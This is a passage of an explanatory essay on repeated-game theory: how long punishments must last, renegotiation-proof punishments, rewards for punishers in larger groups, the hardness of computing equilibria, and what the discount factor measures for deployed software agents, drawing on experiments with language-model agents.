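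Extending the punishment beyond the first few days deters few additional agents. Going from three days to forever lowers the threshold for δ only from 0.544 to 0.5. But if an agent does defect, the longer punishment causes much larger losses. At δ = 0.9, two days of mutual defection reduce the defector's discounted payoff by 1.71, which already exceeds its gain of 1. Under grim trigger, the defector and the innocent agent each lose 9.

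These lengths depend on the payoffs. In the traveler's dilemma from *CoopEval*, a seller gains 1 by undercutting and loses 3 in each round of punishment, so one round deters undercutting when δ is at least 1/3. In that benchmark's trust game, the second player gains 10 by keeping everything and loses only 6 in each round of punishment. One round therefore cannot deter the second player from keeping everything, and two rounds can only if δ is at least about 0.884.

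In the three-action game, the agents can punish by defecting or penalising. At δ = 0.9, either two days of mutual defection or one day of mutual penalising would work. The two days of defection reduce each agent's undiscounted payoff by 2, while the day of penalising reduces it by 4. Patient agents therefore lose less with the milder punishment, and the harsher one is useful mainly when they are impatient.

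### One punishment per player

In Theorem 1, every deviation leads to the same n rounds of punishment, although a strategy in a repeated game could respond differently to every possible history. It could, for example, punish large deviations more than small ones and repeat offences more than first ones.

Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, proves that any path of play that arises in a subgame-perfect equilibrium without randomised strategies can be supported by a simple strategy profile. For n players, such a profile needs only n + 1 paths, an initial path and one punishment path for each player. Whenever a player deviates from any path, everyone moves to the start of that player's punishment path, so a player who deviates from its own punishment restarts it.

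The argument requires each player to have a worst subgame-perfect equilibrium. Suppose some equilibrium deters a player from deviating by threatening a low future payoff. The threat is credible, so the payoff cannot be lower than in that player's worst equilibrium. If the players instead respond to every deviation by switching to the deviator's worst equilibrium, the deviator does no better than under the original threat and still has no reason to deviate. The punishers will carry out this punishment because it is itself an equilibrium. Abreu calls a set of these worst punishments, one for each player, an optimal penal code.

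In the three-action game, both agents' punishments can be the same path, one day of mutual penalising followed by permanent cooperation. At δ = 1/4 this is an optimal penal code, because the punishment gives each agent an average payoff of exactly −1. An agent following the code needs to remember only the previous day. It cooperates on the first day. After that, it cooperates if both agents cooperated or both penalised the day before, and otherwise it penalises.

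Abreu contrasts his result with the undiscounted theory, in which punishments have to "fit the crime". The lengths of 3, 17, 90 and 566 rounds in the earlier table are an example, since each depends on which punishment a player failed to carry out.

Abreu's theorem applies when players choose simultaneously in each round, a condition the two service agents may not meet. *When the Punishment Must Fit the Crime* (Mailath, Nocke and White, 2004) gives two examples of repeated games with sequential moves within a round where players can sustain an outcome only if the response depends on what the deviator did as well as on who deviated. If one agent delivers its cleaned data in the morning and the other sends its forecast in the afternoon, they move in sequence. The second agent can then respond to a poor delivery on the same day, and its best response may depend on how poor the delivery was.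 One fixed punishment per agent may still be enough, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

### Agreeing to skip the punishment

Like the owners who reset their agents after a defection, the agents may want to abandon a punishment together, even if neither would do so alone. After a defection in the three-action game, both are about to get −2, but both would get 2 if they immediately returned to cooperating. Agents that can exchange messages could agree to do so. If they expect to agree every time, they expect no punishment for defecting, so the threat no longer deters them.

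Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, object to punishments that hurt both players. They consider it inconsistent to sustain cooperation by threatening mutual defection after a single lapse. If the players believe they can sustain cooperation, they have little reason to give it up because one of them once cheated.

Their minimum requirement for an equilibrium that can survive such talks is weak renegotiation-proofness. An equilibrium meets this requirement if no history leads to a continuation that is worse for both players than the continuation after some other history. Otherwise, players in the worse continuation could agree to switch to the better one. Grim trigger fails this requirement because mutual defection is worse for both agents than the cooperation they started with. Finite mutual defection and mutual penalising fail for the same reason.

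A renegotiation-proof punishment has to hurt the offender without hurting the punisher. Farrell and Maskin find one in the prisoner's dilemma. For a set number of rounds the offender cooperates while the other player defects, and then both cooperate again.

In the two-action game, one such day is enough. The agent that sent worthless work yesterday delivers the full service today and accepts worthless work in return. It gets 0 instead of 2, and its partner gets 3. An agent that defects while both are cooperating gains 1 that day and loses 2 the next, so it does not benefit if δ is at least 1/2. An offender that refuses to make amends gets 1 today instead of 0, but this postpones its punishment to tomorrow, when it loses 2. The same condition therefore deters refusal, and 1/2 is also the threshold for grim trigger.

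Tit for tat begins with the same day of one-sided defection, but the original offender retaliates the next day, and the two agents take turns defecting forever. Under finite punishment, the offender treats its partner's defection as deserved, so both agents can cooperate from then on.

From the start of this punishment, the offender averages 2δ and the punisher 3 − δ. The punisher has no reason to agree to skip it, since forgiving immediately would give it only 2. No other feasible arrangement would be better for both agents either, because these average payoffs lie on the outer edge of the diamond of feasible payoffs. At δ = 0.9 the offender averages 1.8 and the punisher 2.1, so a defection reduces their combined payoff much less than under grim trigger, which would leave both with 1.

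Van Damme (1986) proves in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible and individually rational outcome of the game, not only steady cooperation, with punishments that always profit the punisher. Farrell and Maskin reply in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989) and credit him with correcting a claim about cooperation in this game that one of them had made in early versions of notes circulated in 1983 and 1984. They add that mutual cooperation is renegotiation-proof at exactly the discount factors at which it is subgame perfect.

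A punishment that benefits the punisher also removes an awkward feature of Theorem 1, which is that the innocent agent depends on the cheat to enforce the rules during mutual penalising. According to a review of van Damme's *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989), the usual punishments are rational for the punisher only if the original deviator would punish a failure to punish.

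Renegotiation is more restrictive in the three-action game. Farrell and Maskin show that the punisher must get at least its usual payoff in the first round of the offender's worst punishment. An agent that penalises gets at most 0, so the punisher must defect or cooperate instead, and the offender can then get at least 1 by defecting. The worst punishment therefore leaves the offender with an average of at least 1. For agents that can talk and do not randomise, cooperation again requires a δ of at least 1/2, rather than the 1/4 that mutual penalising would otherwise allow.

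Randomising recovers part of that range. Suppose the offender cooperates for a day while the punisher penalises with probability 1/3 and defects with probability 2/3. The punisher's expected payoff is still 2, the offender's is −2/3, and the threshold falls to 3/8. But the punisher would rather defect for certain and get 3, so the offender has to be able to verify that the punisher randomised.

Farrell and Maskin also apply their test to pairs of firms that have no production costs and collude to earn the highest joint profit. Under the ordinary folk theorem, sufficiently patient firms can divide this profit in any way that leaves both with something. If the firms can renegotiate, each must get more than one ninth of the profit when they compete by choosing quantities, and the minimum rises to almost a third when they compete on price. Under price competition, a firm can take the whole market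 by slightly undercutting its competitor, so it is hard to set prices that punish one firm while the other still earns well.

In some games, no punishment can hold down one player's payoff without also holding down the other's. Farrell and Maskin describe a version of stone-scissors-paper in which the winner gets 1 and both get 0 if they tie. Two players could average 1/2 each by taking turns to win, while the one-shot equilibrium gives each 1/3. But any choice of actions that limits what one player can get limits the other's payoff at least as much, so no payoffs above the one-shot equilibrium are weakly renegotiation-proof, however patient the players are.

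That game is an exception. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, prove that for almost all choices of payoffs in finite two-player games, sufficiently patient players have an efficient weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium, meaning that no feasible outcome would be better for both. Guenther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2018), in *A Note on Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, found a counterexample to one step in the proof of Farrell and Maskin's theorem and repaired the proof by making the theorem's general conditions slightly more demanding. The day of amends in the two-action game does not depend on that step, because one can check each agent's incentives directly.

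## Three or more agents: rewarding those who punish

Two agents can always hold each other to their minmax values at the same time, because each has only one opponent to punish. In a larger group this may be impossible, since an action that helps hold one member to its minmax value may raise the payoff that another can get.

Some groups avoid the problem, such as three agents that exchange services and can only cooperate or defect, as in the two-action game. When all three defect, none can get more than its minmax value, so mutual punishment works as it does between two agents. In other games, no set of actions holds every agent to its minmax value at once, and in some of these the folk theorem fails.

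### Three players with one payoff

Fudenberg and Maskin show this with a game in which three players each choose X or Y. Everyone gets 1 if all three choices match and 0 otherwise.

Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different options, because the third cannot match both. Each player's minmax value is therefore 0. But with only two options, at least two of the three players always choose the same one, and the remaining player can get 1 by joining them. No combination of actions therefore minmaxes all three at once, as Ray points out in his lecture notes.

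Randomising lowers what that player can get, but only to 1/4. If the players randomise independently between X and Y, at least two of them each choose X at least half the time, or at least two each choose Y at least half the time. In the first case, those two both choose X at least a quarter of the time, so the third player can get at least 1/4 by choosing X. In the second case, the third player can do the same with Y. Some player can therefore get at least 1/4 in any round, whatever the strategies prescribe.

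Now let α be the lowest average payoff in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. In the first round of that equilibrium, some player can get at least 1/4 by deviating. Whatever happens next must also be an equilibrium, so it gives that player at least α. The deviation is unprofitable only if

α ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δα, which simplifies to α ≥ 1/4.

The discount factor δ cancels out, so more patience does not help. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium pays at least 1/4, whereas the folk theorem would require an equilibrium for every feasible payoff above 0.

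Threats that are not credible could sustain the lower payoffs. Suppose a public signal tells the players to match in one round out of ten on average, which gives them an average payoff of 0.1. A player who matches the others when the signal calls for a mismatch gets 1 in that round. The threat of a permanent mismatch deters this if δ is at least 10/11, so the arrangement is a Nash equilibrium. But the punishers also get 0 during the punishment, and one of them could raise everyone's payoff to 1 by switching to the option the other two have chosen.

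The group cannot reward the punishers for continuing, because the deviator would be rewarded too. It also cannot threaten a punisher who stops punishing without threatening everyone else equally.

In this game, the failure rules out only outcomes that nobody wants. The players can match in every round and get 1 each without any threats, because matching is a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. A team of AI agents that all maximise one shared score would be in the same position. The failure may matter more when only some agents share a payoff, such as two agents from one firm that both maximise the firm's total profit. *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games* (Abreu, Dutta and Smith, 1994) cites a three-player example by Benoit and Krishna in which only two players have identical payoffs and the theorem still fails.

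### A bonus for the punishers

Fudenberg and Maskin's Theorem 2 restores the folk theorem for groups whose members' payoffs can vary separately. The strategies have three phases:

1. Everyone follows the target path until a single player deviates.
2. The others hold the deviator to its minmax value for a set number of rounds.
3. The group then moves permanently to a new path. The deviator gets less than its original target but more than its minmax value. Each of the others gets a small bonus on top of what it would have got at this stage if it had been the deviator.

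If a player deviates during the second or third phase, the second phase starts again with that player as the target. The strategies ignore simultaneous deviations by several players.

Suppose three agents each have a minmax value of 0 and a target payoff of 2, and nobody can get more than 5 in a round. After a punishment, the deviator gets 1.5 a round and the other two get 1.6 each. The punishers end up with less than their original 2, but the bonus of 0.1 still gives them a reason to punish, because a punisher that stops early is punished itself and then gets 1.5 a round.

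An agent that deviates from the target path gets at most 5 once, then 0 during the punishment, then 1.5 a round. Fudenberg and Maskin choose the number of punishment rounds, N, so that N + 1 times the final payoff exceeds the largest payoff from deviating. Three rounds are enough here, because 4 × 1.5 is 6, which is more than 5. A sufficiently patient agent then prefers to stay on the path.

During the punishment, the deviator is already playing its best reply. Departing from the prescribed action would still earn it at most 0 and would delay the 1.5. This is one reason its payoff after the punishment must exceed its minmax value. The other is that it must have something to lose by deviating again on the final path.

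A punisher may lose heavily in each punishment round, but only for a fixed number of rounds. If it gives up, it loses the bonus forever. For an agent that is patient enough, even a tiny permanent bonus outweighs the temporary loss. The older construction, in which each finite punishment needed the threat of a longer one to enforce it, had no such permanent reward.

Some members may be bystanders, who lose nothing by taking part in the punishment. They have no reason to abandon it, even without a bonus, and they also become targets if they do. On the final path, punishers and bystanders face the same choice as on the target path. If they deviate, they get at most 5 once, then 0 for three rounds, and then 1.5 instead of 1.6.

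Ray's notes use a slightly different version, in which the deviator returns to its full target payoff and the punishers get more than theirs. This is impossible if the target gives the group its largest possible total payoff, so his theorem guarantees only payoffs as close to the target as one likes. For a target of 2, a bonus of 0.1 and payoffs between −5 and 5, his conditions guarantee an equilibrium if the punishment lasts three rounds and δ is at least about 0.9975. A lower δ may be enough in a particular game, because these conditions cover even the case where punishing lowers the punishers' own payoffs as much as possible.

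### How much patience a small bonus requires

A simplified calculation that counts only the bonus shows how patience depends on its size. Suppose punishing costs an agent 1 a round for three rounds and then earns it an extra 0.1 in every later round. The bonus covers the cost if

0.1 × δ³/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + δ + δ².

This simplifies to δ³ ≥ 1/1.1, so δ must be at least about 0.969. The minimum would be about 0.909 if the punishment lasted one round and 0.991 if it lasted ten.

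In Theorem 2, an agent that refuses to punish also becomes the next target, which lowers the δ required. Suppose it would otherwise get 1.5 a round, and refusing brings three rounds at 0. It then has reason to punish when δ is at least about 0.64, and the bonus makes little difference. But if the agent lost 3 a round by punishing, it would lose 9 in total, before discounting, compared with only 4.5 from being punished itself. It would then refuse at any δ without the bonus, but would punish with it if δ were at least about 0.979.

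A larger group may also have to divide the reward among more punishers. Suppose all the bonuses come from the deviator, who gives up 1 a round on the final path. Two punishers can then get 0.5 each, ten 0.1 each and a hundred 0.01 each. If each punisher has to lose the full 1 a round for three rounds, the simplified formula requires a δ of about 0.874, 0.969 and 0.997 respectively. If the punishers can divide that loss as well as the reward, group size does not affect this calculation.

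### Which groups can separate rewards from punishments

Theorem 2 assumes full dimensionality, which means that the set of feasible payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players. With three players, the set must be a three-dimensional solid, but in the matching game it is only a line segment from 0 for everyone to 1 for everyone.

The full dimensionality condition is stricter than necessary. Suppose three firms' agents compete for a fixed number of customers, and each agent's payoff is the number it wins. The payoffs always add up to the same total, so they lie in a plane and the condition fails. Yet the group can still reward one agent at another's expense.

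Abreu and colleagues prove that the folk theorem holds as long as no two players have equivalent payoffs. Two players' payoffs are equivalent if one is always the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The proof requires a final path for each player that is worse for that player than any other player's final path. No such paths exist when two players have equivalent payoffs, because any path that is worse for one is also worse for the other. They also correct a minor error in the 1986 proof, which did not cover targets on the lower boundary of the feasible set.

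Their condition is also necessary in games where no two players can be held to their lowest individually rational payoffs at once. In symmetric games where players can hold each other to these payoffs at the same time, the folk theorem can hold even if everyone's payoffs are equivalent.

For groups that do not meet the condition, the economist Wen replaced the minmax value with an "effective" minmax value. It allows for the fact that any player with equivalent payoffs can protect the whole set of such players. Yoon (2003), in *The effective minimax value of asynchronously repeated games*, illustrates it with two players who always get the same payoff:

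| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Down** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

The column player can hold the row player to 1 by choosing Right, but the row player cannot hold the column player below 2, because the column player can always choose Left. Because the two players always receive the same payoff, the effective minmax value is 2 for both. In the three-player matching game, this value is 1/4 if players can randomise, which equals the lower limit in Fudenberg and Maskin's proof. Wen showed that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs above their effective minmax values.

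Taking turns can change the result. According to Yoon, if only one player can move in each round of a game with identical payoffs, sufficiently patient players always get the best payoff, which is 3 in this example.

### What a group of agents would have to organise

Before a group of AI agents can punish anyone, they have to agree on who deviated. If two agents minmax one member while a third minmaxes another, the punishment may not harm either target enough, and each agent may look to the others as if it is deviating. The theorem's strategies also leave simultaneous deviations unpunished, which is a particular problem for agents built on the same model because they may make the same mistake at the same time.

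The agents also need to start and stop punishing together. Abreu and colleagues use a public random signal to decide after each punishment round whether to continue. The agents must all see the same signal and remember whom they are punishing, but they do not have to count rounds.

Finally, the group has to deliver the bonus for as long as the relationship lasts. It could give the punishers a slightly larger share of the work they want, or charge the deviator slightly more. Ten agents need 21 instructions: a target path, ten punishments and ten final paths. If punishers have to randomise and the others see only the resulting actions, Abreu and colleagues add up to one further path for each pair of deviator and punisher, which could bring the total to 111.

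Without such rules, agents can free-ride on punishment. If one agent's sanction is enough to deter cheating, each agent would prefer that someone else bear the loss from imposing it. Theorem 2 addresses this by assigning every member a part in the punishment and treating failure to carry it out as a new deviation.

In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much to contribute to a common project that benefits everyone, and keeps the rest. Experiments on these games usually make punishment optional. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares language-model agents with people in a game where members can pay to punish each other. The option raised people's final-round contributions by about twelve tokens but lowered the agents' by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, depending on the size of the model. The amount of punishment an agent received had almost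 no correlation with how much it dealt out in the next round. Software converted the agents' written decisions into numbers, which may have introduced errors.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also gave language-model agents the option of costly punishments and rewards, and found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, became free-riders. Neither experiment tests Theorem 2, in which agents are assigned to punish and penalised if they refuse, but they suggest that giving agents a way to punish is not enough to make them organise enforcement.

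### Finding an equilibrium in the first place

The folk theorem proves that suitable strategies exist, but the agents or their developers still have to find them. For two players this is relatively easy. Littman and Stone (2005), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games*, present a method whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the game. According to Andersen and Conitzer, it computes each player's minmax value and then finds a mixture of outcomes that gives both players more. The method applies to long-run average payoffs without discounting, and it guarantees only a Nash equilibrium, so the threats may not be credible.

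With three players, even the first step, finding a player's minmax value, can be intractable. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) proves that approximating this value to within 3/n² is NP-hard when each player has n actions. An efficient method that worked for every such game would also efficiently solve a large class of problems for which no efficient method is known.

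Their proof builds a game from the puzzle of whether a network can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbouring points match. Two punishers each name a point and a colour for it, while the target tries to guess one of the points. The target also wins if the punishers give the same point different colours or neighbouring points the same colour. If the network can be coloured, the punishers can choose points at random and hold the target's chance of winning to 1/n, where n is now the number of points. If it can't, the target can win with probability at least 1/n + 1/(3n²). Computing the minmax value accurately enough to distinguish these cases would therefore solve the puzzle.

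Borgs and colleagues show that finding an equilibrium is hard in general, even by methods that don't compute minmax values. They take a two-player game and add a "kibitzer", who picks one of the players and suggests a different action. That player pays the kibitzer whatever it would have gained by following the suggestion, or receives from the kibitzer whatever it would have lost. The kibitzer can profit unless the two players are in a Nash equilibrium of the original one-shot game. Finding an equilibrium of the repeated three-player game therefore means finding one for the original one-shot game, and no efficient general method for that is known. The result also covers approximate equilibria and a wide range of discount factors.

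These are worst-case results, and many games are easy. In the three-agent exchange of services, a developer can see immediately that mutual defection is an equilibrium. Borgs and colleagues also give an efficient way to approximate minmax values when players have a fixed number of actions and their payoffs depend only on how many others choose each one, as in a public goods game with a few contribution levels. But in games where many players choose routes through a congested network, computing minmax values is again intractable in general.

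The difficulty remains when agents learn their strategies. Borgs and colleagues conclude that, with three or more players, no efficient general-purpose learning rule can always be a best reply to itself, if the problem is as hard as researchers believe. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) shows that players can learn certain subgame-perfect equilibria under additional conditions, including limits on how strongly strategies depend on past play. One of its algorithms also assumes access to a solver for a difficult optimisation problem, and another requires opponents to change their strategies slowly.

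Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, avoid the hardness result by assuming that the players have limited computing power, can remember earlier calculations and can use public-key encryption. Approximate equilibria can then be found efficiently. After a deviation, the punishers use their moves in the game to exchange a secret random seed. This lets them coordinate random moves that the deviator cannot predict, which may hold it to a lower payoff than independent randomising would. In the basic version, the punishment lasts forever. A second version makes the threats credible by using finite punishment, and the players regularly replace their encryption keys so that nobody can gain much by breaking one.

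## What the discount factor measures for a deployed agent

Each threshold so far is a minimum value of δ, but what δ measures is not obvious when the players are software. Textbooks usually introduce it as a measure of impatience. A future punishment can also deter less because the two agents may never meet again, or because the partner may no longer know who cheated it.

### Patience, survival and recognition

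For a deployed agent, one can write δ as a product:

δ = β × s × a

Here β is pure time preference, the weight on a payoff that is certain to arrive one round later. The continuation probability s is the chance that the same pair meets again. The last factor, a, is the chance that the partner still has a record of the past and attributes it to the right agent.

The factors multiply because a punishment needs all of them. Suppose an agent defects today. If the pair never meets again, the agent escapes punishment. If they meet but the partner has lost the record, the partner treats the agent as a newcomer and cooperates, so the agent gets its usual 2. If they meet and the partner recognises the agent, the punishment arrives, and β determines how much it matters to the agent. For a punishment due two rounds from now, the factors apply in each round, so its weight is δ².

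This assumes that a lost record stays lost and that both agents then start again from cooperation. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* uses the same arithmetic in a proof where players discard the history with a fixed probability after each round. If that probability is 0.4, a player with discount factor δ has the same incentive to deviate as a player with discount factor 0.6δ in a game without restarts.

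Time preference hardly matters when software agents trade frequently. A firm that discounts money at 5% a year has a β of about 0.99987 if its agent trades once a day, and about 0.9999999 if it trades once a minute. This discounting would matter as much as the risk of separation only if the pair could expect to keep trading for about twenty years. Liang and Xu (2026) split δ similarly in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, writing it as e^(−(α+λ)Δt), where α is a rate of time preference, λ is the risk of a breakdown per unit of time and Δt is the time between rounds. They consider breakdown risk the more natural interpretation when rounds take seconds.

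Whether faster trading helps depends on what ends the relationship. If the firms' contract has a 10% chance of cancellation each month, then at one round a minute s is about 0.999998, and almost any punishment deters defection. But if a marketplace assigns a different partner for three jobs in ten, s is 0.7 however quickly the jobs follow each other.

If the partner in that marketplace recognises the agent with probability 0.6 when they meet again, δ is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, since β is practically 1. In the two-action game, an agent facing permanent Nash reversion would average 2.16 by defecting and 2 by cooperating, so the threat does not deter defection. No other punishment in that game can sustain steady cooperation either, because δ is below 1/2. In the three-action game, one round of mutual penalising is still enough, as long as the agents cannot agree to skip it, because a defector gains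 1 and then expects to lose 4 × 0.42 = 1.68.

Better records could make up for a high turnover of partners. With s still at 0.7, Nash reversion would sustain cooperation if the partner recognised the agent at least 71.4% of the time, and one round of mutual penalising would do so at 35.7% or more.

Recovering a lost record later would not be enough for the partner to deter defection. Suppose the partner checks its log before a random 60% of meetings and defects whenever it finds the old offence. Compared with mutual cooperation, an agent that always defects loses 1 at those meetings and gains 1 at the others, an average loss of 0.2 per meeting. It can expect about 2.3 further meetings, so it loses about 0.47 in total, less than the 1 it gains by defecting today.

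### Whose future counts

A language-model agent may exist for only one session, after which its context disappears. In the experiments in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026), each game lasted one to five rounds and began with a fresh context, so the model saw only that game's history. If an agent's objective covers only its own session, punishment in a later session cannot deter it. The firm that deployed the agent still bears the loss if the partner remembers the firm, so the firm's δ can be high even when the session's δ is zero.

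Giving an agent a lasting log mainly changes its partner's incentives. The agent can punish a defection only if it remembers it, so the log raises the *partner's* δ. The agent's own δ depends on whether the partner can still identify it. If a firm replaces its agent and passes on both the log and the identity, nothing changes for either side. A successor that gets only the log escapes punishment for its predecessor's defections, and one that gets only the identity cannot punish the partner's earlier defections. The values of 0.7 and 0.6 above are illustrations and do not come from any deployment.

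The firm also has to make the agent act with the firm's own patience. Liang and Xu distinguish a firm's "economic patience", its real cost of delay, from the agent's "strategic patience", the discount factor in its prompt. In most of their 9,840 negotiations, a buyer agent and a seller agent each saw both discount factors in their prompts, then bargained over a quantity and a payment. Among the factors that the main experiment varied, these discount factors explained 90% of the variation in how the agents divided the gains. Buyers with a factor of 0.9 facing sellers with 0.4 got 70.9% of the gains, while buyers with 0.4 facing sellers with 0.9 got 40.2%. Theory predicted about 91% and 13%, so the agents responded in the predicted direction but too weakly. Each negotiation concerned a single contract, so these results do not show that a discount factor in the prompt would make an agent respect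 the threat of punishment in later deals.

According to Liang and Xu, commercial negotiating systems such as Pactum and Arkestro give their agents contract terms, permitted ranges and fallback rules, but no discount factor. When Liang and Xu removed discounting from their own prompts, bargaining lengthened from an average of 3.39 rounds to 4.02, and the agents captured about the same share of the possible gains.

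A firm could also prompt its agent to be more patient than the firm itself. If the firm's true δ is 0.42 and the prompt specifies 0.9, an agent that follows the prompt will cooperate under Nash reversion, although the firm would do better if the agent defected. The partner can rely on this cooperation only if the firm cannot secretly edit the prompt. Punishments written into code have the same commitment problem.

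Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise its rewards, also uses a discount factor, which the developer chooses for training. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, shows how this choice determines whether cooperating or defecting is worth more in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. With a training discount of 0.4, cooperating with a grim-trigger partner is worth 5.0 in total and defecting 5.67. At 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5. Cooperating is worth more only when the discount factor is above 1/2, so an experimenter who finds defection at 0.4 and cooperation at 0.6 has measured that threshold and learned little about the learning algorithm.

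The training discount needed to sustain cooperation also depends on the punishment. In the same game, tit for tat needs a discount of at least 2/3. At 0.6, an agent facing tit for tat can get 7.81 by alternating between defection and cooperation, which is more than it would get by always cooperating. Cooperation requires memory too, because an agent that cannot condition its actions on the past can sustain only mutual defection. One bit of memory is enough for grim trigger.

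After training, an agent may respond to what it observes in the way that training rewarded, without any further use of the discount factor. An agent trained with a discount factor of 0.99 might keep cooperating in a relationship that ends tomorrow, and one trained at 0.4 might defect against a partner it will meet for years. The training discount factor therefore helps explain an agent's habits, but it does not show that the agent has a matching preference between present and future rewards. Researchers have to study the agent's choices to find out whether it does.

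### Time preference in language models

One way to measure time preference is to offer a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found that language models discount the future three to eight times less steeply than people. Under the usual scoring, a reward D days away is worth 1/(1 + kD) of its immediate value, where k is the discount rate. The paper's estimates of k were below 0.005 for the models and about 0.013 for people, so $100 in 30 days is worth at least $87 today to the models and about $72 to a typical person. If an agent applied even the human rate to rounds one minute apart, its discount factor β would be within 0.00001 of 1.

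These averages may not reflect a stable preference. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also offered models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, and stated a deadline. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, still chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended largely on the order of the options. Of the 30 models tested, only frontier models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, o3 and the Claude family chose correctly at least 95% of the time. Some of the smaller Claude models reached that rate by using a simple rule that failed at longer horizons.

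Ordinary discounting implies that a model should be more willing to wait when the delay is shorter or the extra reward is larger. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most of the models tested, including several reasoning models, did not show this pattern. If that result holds, no single δ describes their choices.

Telling a model to be patient may not help either. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) compares the same models when prompted to focus on the future and on the present. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok3-mini came close to the intended shift, and GPT-4o discounted the future more steeply when told to focus on it. These are older models, and the instruction was general. Liang and Xu put an explicit number into a payoff formula, which may be why their prompts had a much clearer effect.

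Choices about money may also be a poor guide to behaviour in games. Abels and colleagues compared one-off tests of three models' preferences with the models' choices in three social dilemmas. The models gave about equal weight to their own payoff and their partner's in the tests, but the estimated weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero in the games. The tests did not cover time preference, but a similar gap could appear between measured time preference and behaviour in games.

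δ is also hard to identify from play. As Abels and colleagues point out, a model may contribute little to a common project because it discounts later benefits, fails to plan ahead or gives little weight to its partner's payoff. Their method therefore estimates all of these together, with separate parameters for discounting and for looking only one round ahead. The two affect deterrence similarly, since a model that considers only the current round behaves as if δ were 0, however patient its answers to questions about money are.

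### A known last round

When both firms know the date of their last exchange, s falls to zero on that date. In both running games, neither firm then has a reason to cooperate in the last exchange, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the one before it, and so on back to the first, as in the earlier 30-day example.

The result changes if the stage game has several Nash equilibria, because players can then use the final rounds as a reward or a punishment. Suppose each agent in the two-action game could also suspend the connection. If both suspend, each gets −1. If only one suspends, it gets 0 and the other gets −2. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and mutual suspension is now one too.

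In a 30-day arrangement, the agents can now cooperate for 29 days and defect on the last, each threatening to suspend the connection for all remaining days if anyone defects early. An agent that defects on day 29 gains 1 that day but gets −1 instead of 1 on day 30. The threat deters this if δ is at least 1/2, and an agent that defects earlier loses even more. The threat is credible because neither agent gains by reopening the connection alone.

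In larger groups, a finite-horizon folk theorem can hold even if only one player has two different equilibrium payoffs. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, gives a three-player example in which only the third player does. The prospect of the better payoff makes that player willing to take an unattractive action shortly before the end. This changes what the second player can get in equilibrium, and the second player's behaviour can then be used to influence the first. Without discounting, this chain reaches the second player if the game lasts at least 5 rounds and the first if it lasts at least 19. The folk theorem holds when such a chain reaches every player. Demeze-Jouatsa (2018), in *A note on "Necessary and sufficient conditions for the perfect finite horizon folk theorem"*, found that Smith's strategies can fail when two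 players have equivalent payoffs. In one example, a player raises its long-run average payoff from 1.5 to at least 1.6 by repeatedly provoking its own punishment. Smith's theorem still holds, but it needs a different proof.

Doubt about the other agent can also prevent unravelling. Suppose a firm thinks its partner probably runs an agent that always defects, but may run fixed grim-trigger code that cooperates until someone defects. With n rounds left and no discounting, the firm's agent could cooperate in every round but the last, switching to defection earlier if the partner defects. Compared with always defecting, this loses 1 against the defector and gains n − 1 against the grim-trigger code. Cooperating is worthwhile if the chance of facing that code is at least 1/n, or about 3.3% in a 30-day arrangement.

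A partner that is not running such code then has a reason to imitate it, at least until the end is near. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) show more generally that if players have a small doubt about each other's payoffs, equilibria of a long but finite game can approximate any feasible payoffs above the minmax values. The unravelling argument does not apply, because it assumes that everyone knows everyone's payoffs.

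An agent's last round may not be the last for its firm. If the firm retires the agent on a known date but a successor takes over its identity and log, the relationship continues and cooperation does not have to unravel backward from that date.

### Unequal and unknown discount factors

Both firms face the same chance of meeting again, but one may be much easier to identify. Suppose s is 0.95, the second agent recognises the first 95% of the time, and the first recognises the second only 45% of the time. The first agent's discount factor is then about 0.90 and the second's is about 0.43, which is too low for steady cooperation in the two-action game.

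The lopsided arrangement from earlier, in which the second agent defects on 40% of days, still works. The threat of Nash reversion is enough to make the second agent stick to it whenever that agent's δ is at least about 0.417. The first agent needs a δ of at least 5/6, which it has. The second agent, which is harder to hold to account, therefore gets the better terms, so a firm may have little reason to make its agent easy to identify.

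*Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* notes that differences in time preference itself can also enlarge the set of feasible payoffs. Suppose the first agent weights the next round by 0.9 and the second by 0.4. The second could take the payoff of 3 in the first round, and the first could take it in every later round. Their discounted averages would be 2.7 for the first agent and 1.8 for the second, a total of 4.5, compared with 4 from steady cooperation. The second agent would not stick to this plan, since it would get 0 in every round after the first, but less extreme trades may be sustainable.

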